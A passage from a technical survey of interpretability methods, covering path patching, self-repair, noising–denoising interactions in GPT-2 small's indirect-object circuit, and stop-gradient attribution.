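| Noising | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) | input, at a | total indirect effect | 4 |
| Denoising | Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') | input, at a' | pure indirect effect | 1 |
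| Causal tracing | as denoising, with a noised prompt as a' | input, at the noised prompt | pure indirect effect, averaged over noise | n/a |
| Zero ablation, one input | Y(a) − Y(a, 0) | input, at a | effect on a of moving the mediator to 0 | 8 |
| Mean ablation, one input | Y(a) − Y(a, m), m = average | input, at a | effect on a of moving the mediator to its average | 2 at m = 1.5 |
| Zero or mean ablation, two inputs | Y(a, m) − Y(a', m) | mediator, at m | controlled direct effect | 1 at m = 0; 5.5 at m = 1.5 |
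| Resampling from corrupted prompts, against the clean run | E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, G(a'))] | input, at a | randomized indirect effect plus the cost of mismatched activations | 4 |
| Resampling from clean and from corrupted prompts | E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a'))] | input, at a | randomized indirect effect | 4 |
| Resampling, two inputs | E[Y(a, G(a'))] − E[Y(a', G(a'))] | mediator's distribution | randomized direct effect | 4 |

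## Holding downstream components fixed: path patching, clamping and self-repair

In every patching operation so far, the components after the patched one recompute, so a change to one head reaches the output by every available route. An experimenter can instead *clamp* the later components, freezing them at their values from the unpatched run. The change then reaches the output only by the direct route through the residual stream.

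McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use this difference to define a component's total and direct effects, with the component as the treatment. The total effect is the change in output when the component's activation changes and all later components recompute. The direct effect is the change in output when all other components keep their recorded values. If the replacement activation comes from the corrupted prompt and the run is otherwise clean, the drop in output that measures the component's total effect is also the total indirect effect of changing the prompt.

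The two can differ even in sign. Suppose a head H feeds a later component C, and the output adds them together:

H = 2A
C = 4 − 1.5H
Y = H + C

On the clean input, A is 1, H is 2, C is 1 and Y is 3. On the corrupted input, A and H are both 0.

| Run on the clean input | H as sent to Y | H as sent to C | C | Y | Drop from the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
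| H patched, C recomputes | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 |
| H patched, C frozen | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only C receives the patched H | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −3 |

The direct effect of H is 2, so H directly raises the output. Its total effect is −1, so the output would be higher without it. Removing H takes away the 2 that it writes, but C then adds 3 more than before. The direct effect and the effect through C sum to the total effect in this network because Y is the sum of H and C.

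### The path-patching algorithm

*Path patching* isolates the effect that one component has on another along chosen routes. Wang and colleagues introduced it to trace the indirect-object circuit backward from the output. They choose a sender, which is an attention head, and a receiver, which is either the query, key or value input of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four runs:

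1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender set to its corrupted output and every other head frozen at its clean output. MLPs and normalization recompute. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the clean prompt once more with nothing frozen, but give the receiver the input recorded in step 3. Everything after the receiver recomputes.

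The effect is the drop in logit difference from run 2 to run 4, which Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. The sender has its clean output in the last run, so the patch can affect only the receiver and components downstream of it.

They began with the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching any of three heads caused a large drop, which identified those heads as the name movers. Patching 10.7 or 11.10, the negative name movers, caused a large increase. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads with a strong effect, the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

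The MLPs recompute in step 3, so a head's direct effect on the logits in this procedure includes any route through later MLPs. McGrath and colleagues freeze the MLPs too, along with the final normalization denominator. The logits are then linear in each component's output, so they can calculate a component's direct effect without another run by multiplying its output by the unembedding matrix and dividing by the recorded denominator.

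| Measurement | Later heads | Later MLPs | Final normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation patching | recompute | recompute | recomputes |
| Path patching to the logits (Wang and colleagues) | frozen | recompute | recomputes |
| Direct effect (McGrath and colleagues) | frozen | frozen | frozen |

A single connection is easier to patch, because the input to each component is a sum of earlier outputs. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, subtract the sender's original output from the receiver's input and add the replacement. The components in between don't change, so this version leaves out the routes through MLPs. ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits automatically, also works on single connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as starting at the output and working backward, deleting each connection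 whose replacement changes the metric by less than a threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network as a tree in which each path starts from its own copy of the input. For the three-node network above, the tree is

Y = H(x₁) + C(H(x₂))

where x₁ feeds the direct path and x₂ feeds the path through C. Giving x₁ the corrupted input and x₂ the clean one yields 1, and the reverse yields 6, as in the table.

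They show that the output of such a run matches Pearl's path-specific construction, with the prompt on the unpatched paths as the baseline. If the baseline is the clean prompt, the drop in output is the total version of the path-specific effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test of induction heads shows how much a short list of paths can miss. In the simplest account, an induction head takes its query and value from the tokens themselves and its key from a previous-token head. They left those paths intact in a small two-layer model and fed random text through all the other paths into the two induction heads. On their scale, 0% is no better than cutting off the induction heads entirely, and 100% matches the original model's loss on every token. The simple account scored 28.2%. Adding paths in which other first-layer heads pass along information about the same tokens raised the score to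 48.6%.

### Components that compensate for a missing one

The choice between clamping and recomputing matters because later components can react strongly to a patch. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup name movers took over. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit difference, now raised it. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts.

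McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior, now called *self-repair*, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it. They used 1,209 factual prompts and resampled one layer at a time. For most prompts and layers, the layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer writes and may also break later layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lowered the favored token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

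McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two reactions. Let y = x + f, where x is normally 1. In the backup version, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes 1 when x is removed, so y is always 1. In the erasure version, f is always −x, so y is always 0. In both versions, x has a total effect of 0 and a direct effect of 1. These effects therefore cannot show whether f is a backup or was cancelling x all along, so we also need to look at what f contributes in the intact run.

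A component's total effect can also be larger than its direct effect. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. But head 18 of layer 24 had a large total effect and only a modest direct one, because it supplies the queries of the heads that write the answer letter.

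These studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile, a large training dataset. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed incomplete self-repair on average. The amount varied widely from token to token for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit, as in the three-node network.

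Part of the compensation came from a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's contribution and do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the responsible neurons varied with the prompt. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

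Self-repair might be an artifact of ablation, which, as Rushing and Nanda point out, can put a model into states that no input would produce. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for compensation in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution to the residual stream tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

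In those models, a layer's direct effect can include output that the next layer routinely removes, so at least compensation by erasure is not just an artifact. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it does not explain the backup name movers.

### Rescaling by normalization

Normalization can produce self-repair even when no later head or MLP changes its output. Let S be the final normalization denominator in the intact run and S′ the denominator after a head is ablated. Suppose the head is in the last layer and nothing else responds. Rushing and Nanda derive

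change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in the denominator offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect because it amplifies everything else in the stream.

The denominator usually shrinks because a useful head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing that output shortens the vector. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, the denominator shrank on 91% under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

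Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They calculate this from the 2% of tokens where each head contributes most, limiting each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and treat the result as a rough indication. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. They recommend freezing normalization during ablation or using path patching.

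*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the softmax that produces attention weights can compensate in a similar way. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both carry the value 1. If an experimenter removes one position's score before the softmax, the other position receives all the attention and the output stays at 1, so the removed position appears irrelevant. If the experimenter instead deletes that position's weight after the softmax and holds the other at 0.5, the output falls to 0.5, and the position appears responsible for half the output.

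### Separating rescaling from backup heads

When a head becomes more important after an ablation, it may have started writing something different, or normalization may only have amplified what it was already writing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which of these explains the backup name movers in GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

Their method looks for heads that matter only after other heads are gone. It measures how much ablating a candidate head changes the model's output, once with the three name movers present and once with them removed:

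growth = size of effect with name movers removed − size of effect with name movers present

The size of an effect is the squared change in the logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities. The comparison is needed because, in the intact model, a fully dormant backup head can look the same as an irrelevant head in every measurement of the head itself.

Gong and colleagues ranked 141 heads by growth and checked the ranking against the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified. They scored the ranking by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Their method scored 0.941, where chance is 0.5. The best method that measured only the intact model scored 0.665.

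They then recorded the normalization denominators from the intact run and reused them in all the ablated runs, so heads and MLPs could still change their outputs but the rescaling stayed fixed. The score rose to 0.983. When they also froze the mean that normalization subtracts, the score was 0.978.

When the denominators were frozen, the backup heads kept about 81% of their growth, so most of that growth reflects a change in what the model's components compute rather than an effect of rescaling. The average growth of the other heads went from roughly zero to clearly negative, so rescaling had been inflating their apparent importance.

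The test is biased toward the method because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second set of five likely backups using only measurements of the intact model, and their method again scored about 0.98. Both results come from a few heads in one small model. The ranking is also less precise than the score may suggest, since only four of the eight known backups were in its top eight.

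The same study measures the compensation directly. Each row below gives a contribution to the logit difference written directly to the output, except the last, which gives the logit difference itself.

| | Name movers present | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
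| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers' direct effect is about nine times their total effect. The backups account for only about half of the compensation by heads, and the other 133 heads account for the rest. These include the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had seen weaken or reverse after the same knockout.

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' reaction supports the answer. The drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, perhaps because the unfrozen components made up some of the difference.

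### What a component writes, and what would happen without it

For the name movers, 2.52 measures what the heads write toward the answer in the intact model, and 0.28 measures what the model would lose without them. Someone who plans to delete the heads needs 0.28, but that number would mislead someone trying to explain how the model normally produces "Mary", because much of the performance that survives the deletion comes from heads that normally contribute little or work against the answer.

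Direct effects can also mislead, because clamping the name movers blocks an S-inhibition head's main route to the output. Path patching from the S-inhibition head to the name movers' queries measures the effect through that route, since the name movers recompute their outputs from the altered queries.

A clamped run also poorly predicts how the model would behave. It can keep backup heads inactive when a name mover is missing, even though the model's own computation would have activated them.

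Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair doesn't necessarily prevent researchers from finding circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. This argument is weaker when compensation hides nearly nine-tenths of an effect, as it does for the three name movers together. Patching only the connection from a name mover to the logits avoids most of the problem. The backup heads still receive the name mover's normal output, so they don't compensate, and only the final normalization can.

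## Interactions: why effects measured one component at a time do not add up

On the indirect-object task, head 9.9 ranks first or twelfth in importance among GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, depending on the direction of the patch. Inserting its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, which is its pure indirect effect. Replacing its output in a clean run lowers the logit difference by 0.294, which is its total indirect effect. The mediated interaction is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, or −2.281.

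Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this interaction for every attention head in the model. Noising is the field's default way of ranking components. Its result always includes the interaction, but researchers have mostly read it as describing the component alone.

### Where the interaction comes from

An attention head adds its output, h, to the residual stream. Let r be everything else in the stream at that point, which is the stream from earlier layers plus the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call r the *bypass*. The earlier stream feeds both the head and its bypass, so it is what statisticians call a recanting witness.

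Later layers receive only the sum r + h, so the output is some function Ψ(r + h). With h' and r' for the corrupted values, the four runs are:

| Run | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean, Y(a) | Ψ(r + h) |
| Clean, with the corrupted head output, Y(a, M(a')) | Ψ(r + h') |
| Corrupted, with the clean head output, Y(a', M(a)) | Ψ(r' + h) |
| Corrupted, Y(a') | Ψ(r' + h') |

Noising measures Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h'), and denoising measures Ψ(r' + h) − Ψ(r' + h'). Both change the head's output by the same amount, but noising keeps the bypass clean while denoising keeps it corrupted. Noising minus denoising is the mediated interaction, so noising equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Denoising equals the path-specific effect through the head, with every bypass connection held at its corrupted value.

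The size of the interaction depends on how curved Ψ is. Let δ_M = h − h' be the change in the head's output and δ_B = r − r' the change in the bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

mediated interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, its matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four values of the stream. The proof uses the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. Each patching effect is the integral of Ψ's slope along δ_M, once with the clean bypass and once with the corrupted one. Their difference is the integral of the change in slope between those two paths, and integrating the second derivative along δ_B gives that change.

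For example, suppose the stream is a single number z, with Ψ(z) = z², and the prompt change moves the head's output from 0 to 1 and the bypass from 0 to 2. Noising gives 3² − 2² = 5 and denoising gives 1² − 0² = 1, so the interaction is 5 − 1 = 4. The formula gives the same result, since the second derivative of z² is 2 and multiplying it by the two changes gives 2 · 1 · 2.

The interaction therefore can't exceed the product of the length of δ_M, the length of δ_B and the greatest curvature in the parallelogram. It is zero if the prompt change leaves either the head or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of moving the head and moving the bypass simply add, as they do when the later layers compute a linear function plus a constant between the four corners.

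The formula helps explain why Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction for attention heads. Their two prompts differed by one pronoun, so both δ_M and δ_B were small.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on models built with Tracr, which compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, because the program reveals the correct circuit. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, so effects usually add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction below 0.00001 for every component and input pair they tried. A method can therefore do well on these models without having to handle the interactions in a trained model.

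### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by their noising effect and by their denoising effect, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
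| Indirect object, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year in a date range | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names ("pABC") | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year in a date range | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

As the bound predicts, the orderings agree when the two prompts are nearly the same and diverge as the prompts become less alike. A researcher who validates a method on subject-verb agreement would see almost no difference between noising and denoising, and could wrongly conclude that the choice between them rarely matters.

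The values for individual heads show what the disagreement consists of. They are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, and the corrupted prompt in each pair uses three unrelated names.

| Head | Group | Pure indirect effect | Mediated interaction | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
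| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.6 copies the right name to the output and has the second-highest pure indirect effect. But replacing its output in a clean run raises the logit difference, so noising ranks it 142nd out of 144, among the most harmful heads.

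Noising also understates the importance of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues described four of their eight backup heads as behaving like name movers. These four rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect, but between 15th and 128th by total indirect effect.

Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. The published circuit has 26 heads, and under noising all nine of its duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26. Under denoising, only one of the nine ranks that high, head 5.5 at 19th. These heads signal that a name has occurred twice, but the corrupted prompt contains three different names, so the signal has nothing to act on in that run. The S-inhibition heads, which receive the signal, also have small pure indirect effects.

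Sampling error can't explain the disagreement, since the 95% margin on head 9.9's pure indirect effect is only 0.073. But pure indirect effects do vary a great deal between prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the effect's average size for 22 of the 26 circuit heads.

### Reading the gap as logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda had already used logic gates to explain one reason why noising and denoising give different results. Suppose the model's output depends only on two components, each of which outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

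| How the output combines them | Denoising one | Noising one | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: both must be 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR: either is enough | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An induction head and the later heads that use its signal resemble an AND gate, while a name mover and its backup resemble an OR gate.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this idea to sort connections. They search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.

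They tested the labels on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. With AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. With ADDER connections, removing two did much more. Removing one OR connection did little, but this is close to the definition of an OR connection. They also found that AND gates tended to join heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function.

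The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some additive connections appear only in that circuit and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits about the same number of connections, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't guarantee correct labels. Combining the two searches produced circuits whose removal damaged the task more than removing equally large noising circuits did, but it made little difference to how well the circuits performed the task on their own.

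Gates also don't describe every pattern in the indirect-object circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a positive interaction for both negative name movers, as an AND gate would produce, but these heads push toward the wrong name. The harm they do depends on the S-inhibition heads. For example, replacing the output of S-inhibition head 8.6 cuts the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. A positive interaction can therefore mean that a helpful head needs the rest of the circuit, or that a harmful head does less damage on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one.

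### Effects of several components together

Researchers usually measure heads one at a time and then draw conclusions about groups of them. For two components A and B, the *cross-interaction* is the effect of noising both minus the two separate effects. For a larger set, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

effect of noising the set = sum of the total indirect effects + sum of the cross-interactions

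with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more components. Each total indirect effect can be split further into a pure indirect effect and a mediated interaction. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million cross-interactions, and measuring the heads individually gives none of them.

The effects of two early MLPs in the date-range task do not add up. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. If the effects added, ablating both would lower it by 0.891. The actual drop is 1.107, so the cross-interaction is 0.216. Each MLP matters more when the other is missing, which suggests that their functions overlap.

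The largest discrepancy appears when the set is the whole circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised different groups of heads on the indirect-object task, at every position in the prompt:

| Heads noised | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head does less damage than noising only the circuit, and did so on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The separate effects of noising the circuit and noising the other heads sum to 6.19, about 2.5 more than the effect of noising both together, so the cross-interaction between the two groups is about −2.5. The other heads push the output toward the right answer when the circuit is intact, but toward the wrong name when it is noised, so noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

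The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it, so it measures only the 1.44. It doesn't show that the same outside heads work against the answer when the circuit is removed.

In the simple gates above, the cross-interaction has the opposite sign from the mediated interaction. If two components form an AND gate, noising either one lowers the output by 1 and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. In an OR gate, noising either one has no effect and noising both lowers the output by 1, so the cross-interaction is +1.

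The signs of the interactions in GPT-2 small fit the circuit's known structure in some places. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that detect repetition, and all 36 interactions were negative, as expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the others detect. Backup heads should give positive interactions, and Gong and colleagues report a large one. Ablating the three name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

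For individual backup heads, the mediated interaction is a poor guide to which heads will take over when others fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising the name movers changed the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 by at most 0.02, even though these heads behave like name movers and have negative mediated interactions, which makes them look like parts of an OR gate. Head 10.2 had a mediated interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were noised. Head 11.2 had almost no mediated interaction, but it went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

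### Whether an effect carries over when another head changes

Suppose that patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5. Using this number to predict what happens after an earlier head changes assumes that the effect would still be 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't test this assumption, and proposes an experiment that can.

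Consider two heads, with the output of each summarized by one number. The upstream head outputs p, and the downstream head computes q = 2p. On the clean prompt, p is 1 and q is 2. Here are two candidate rules for how the model's output depends on them:

Y = p + q
Y = p + q + 5(p − 1)(q − 2p)

Patching the upstream head lets the downstream head recompute, so q − 2p stays at zero and the rules agree. Patching the downstream head leaves p at 1, so p − 1 is zero and the rules agree again. Patching one head at a time therefore cannot distinguish the rules. Setting p to 0 while holding q at 2 does distinguish them, because the first rule then gives 2 and the second gives −8.

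Kadu and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the *blind space* of an experiment. It depends on which internal states the experiment reaches, so a researcher can work it out before looking at any outputs. They prove which polynomial terms can hide for several idealized connections between two components:

| How the downstream value depends on the upstream one | Lowest degree of a term that can hide |
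|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 |
| Normalization | 5 |
| Softmax over two positions, or a sigmoid gate | none can hide |

In the straight-line case, patching one component at a time misses a larger share of the dimensions as the number of components grows. For polynomials of degree three or less, it misses 30.0% with two components and 71.4% with five. The 30% arises because a cubic in two variables has 10 coefficients, but two straight lines that cross at the clean state supply only 7 independent constraints, which leaves 3 dimensions undetermined.

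In a trained network, recomputed values scatter around any fitted curve, so an interaction is usually hard to see rather than invisible. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, patching pairs of attention blocks. For each run, they computed the mean square of the term that would be invisible if the connection were a straight line. In 171 runs, it was more than ten times larger when they patched both blocks than when they patched one at a time. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs shared prompts. The analysis also covers only how visible an interaction would be, not whether the model has one.

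Their direct test is the *four-point contrast*. Let u be a replacement output for an S-inhibition head and v a replacement output for a name mover, and let c mean that a head keeps its clean output. The contrast is

[Y(u, v) − Y(u, c)] − [Y(c, v) − Y(c, c)]

The last bracket is the effect of patching the name mover in an otherwise clean run. The first bracket is the effect of the same patch when the S-inhibition head is also patched. If the contrast is zero, patching the name mover has the same effect in both cases. The test needs two runs that ordinary patching omits, one with both heads patched and one with the S-inhibition head patched while the name mover is held at its clean output.

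Kadu and colleagues paired four S-inhibition heads with three name movers in GPT-2 small and tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair and prompt. In the median run, the root-mean-square contrast over the 256 combinations was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, or about 0.007 logits. The largest contrast within a run was much bigger, typically 17.4% of the name mover's effect.

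Kadu and colleagues then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. The replication would succeed if, in at least seven templates, the contrast stayed below both 0.10 logits and 1% of the full range of outputs that patching the name mover produced. All eight templates met both criteria. However, the thresholds were fairly generous. The researchers set them after seeing the original data, and 1% of the full range was roughly 6.5% of the typical effect.

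The replication also compared the S-inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task, to test whether the contrast for the S-inhibition heads, though small, was larger than for arbitrary heads. The median contrast was 0.012 logits for the S-inhibition heads and 0.0002 for the controls. But only 111 of 268 control runs produced a contrast more than ten times the numerical noise of the computation, too few under the preregistered rule, so the comparison remained unresolved. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. The plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues still describe the overall result as exploratory.

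### Why a small contrast and a large interaction can both be right

A departure of only 2.62% is compatible with head 9.9's mediated interaction nearly canceling its pure indirect effect, because the two measurements vary different things. The four-point contrast changes the forced outputs of two heads and leaves the prompt clean. The mediated interaction changes one head's output together with everything that bypasses that head, including the whole earlier residual stream.

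Changing one S-inhibition head moves the name mover's bypass much less than replacing all the names in the prompt does. The Hessian formula therefore suggests that the same curvature can produce a small interaction in the first experiment and a large one in the second.

S-inhibition heads work by changing where name movers attend, so forcing the name mover's output also removes the main way the two heads depend on each other. One example is a chain in which q = p and Y = q, with p equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising either head lowers Y by 1, and noising both also lowers it by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. The four-point contrast is zero, because p makes no difference once the experimenter forces q. Kadu and colleagues state this limit. Their result is evidence that the model adds the two heads' outputs almost linearly, but it does not show how much an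 S-inhibition head changes a name mover's output.

### Removing the interaction or reporting it

Someone who wants to score one component might try to remove the interaction. Denoising excludes it by definition, but it misses the heads that detect repetition. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interaction but has much the same drawback. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that when the corruption only swaps the two names, noising also leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26.

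Another option is to stop other components from reacting. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch sets of heads while holding some downstream heads, called *witnesses*, at their values from the unpatched run. They average over many choices of witnesses because nobody knows in advance which heads will compensate. Under ordinary noising, the group of backup name movers scores 0.74 and the group of name movers scores 0.14. With witnesses, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which matches the usual description of the circuit.

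The benefit was less clear when *Slaying the Hydra* used this idea to search for circuits in three models. The paper scored each circuit on how well it performed the task alone, how much removing it damaged the task, and how little removing it damaged other tasks. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the score for sparing other tasks but lowered the other two. With one fixed configuration per model, the paper's method scored about the same on average as ranking heads by ordinary noising, although it ran several times faster on the largest model. Pinning better measures what the name movers contribute in the intact model, but it doesn't seem to be a generally better way to find circuits.

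Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction as a separate result, as epidemiologists do. They cite a study in which alcohol appeared to cause infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevent it in older people. A single average effect would have hidden this, the study's most important finding. In a network, a large interaction indicates that a head's measured effect depends heavily on the prompt that supplies the rest of the computation. Measuring the interaction takes little extra compute, since a study that has already noised a component needs only one more patched run per prompt pair, plus a corrupted run that all components share.

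The interaction doesn't belong to the head alone. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (2026), a statistical guide, describes it as the extent to which the direct effect depends on the mediator, and this description is equally valid. Noising includes all of the interaction in the head's effect, while denoising includes none of it, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. The interaction also changes with the output metric and the corrupted prompt, so a study that reports it has to specify both.

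A single interaction score can also combine several mechanisms. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, illustrate this with three random binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If one input is random, the output averages one half whatever the other two are, so the inputs matter only as a trio. Some standard scores give zero interaction for every pair, while others give pairwise interactions of one quarter even though no pair interacts. Aghilar and colleagues propose separate scores for what an input contributes alone, what it duplicates and what it adds in combination. Computing these exactly requires testing every subset of components, which was feasible for 10 components of the indirect-object circuit but would not be for all 144 heads.

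Reporting the interaction seems the better default, because removing it discards real parts of the mechanism and keeping it takes little extra work. Its sign identified the backup heads poorly, so it should be treated as a lead to follow up with group ablations. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's ablation effect after a chosen group is removed equals the sum of all interactions between that head and the group, so one comparison per head measures their total without testing millions of subsets. The result depends on which group is removed. Their score for recovering the known backups was 0.94 when they removed the name movers, but fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance, when they instead removed other trios of heads that did similar damage at similar depths.

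## Stopping gradients: what backward attribution measures when parts are treated as constants

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component, which takes a lot of compute when the components are neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could patch on a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes very slightly. Using gradients instead takes less compute, because one backward pass computes them for every activation in the network.

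A *stop-gradient* instruction leaves the forward pass unchanged but makes the backward pass treat a quantity as a constant. Many attribution methods apply it to normalization denominators, attention patterns or MLP gates, and each choice changes which effect the attributions estimate.

### A gradient is a sum over paths

The chain rule multiplies the local derivatives along each path from input to output, then adds the products. The toy network M = 1 + A, Y = A + M + 3AM has two paths from A to Y. Along the direct path, the derivative of Y with respect to A is 1 + 3M. Along the path through M, it is (1 + 3A) · 1. At A = 1, where M is 2, these are 7 and 4, so the full derivative is 11. With a stop-gradient on M, the second path contributes nothing and the derivative is 7.

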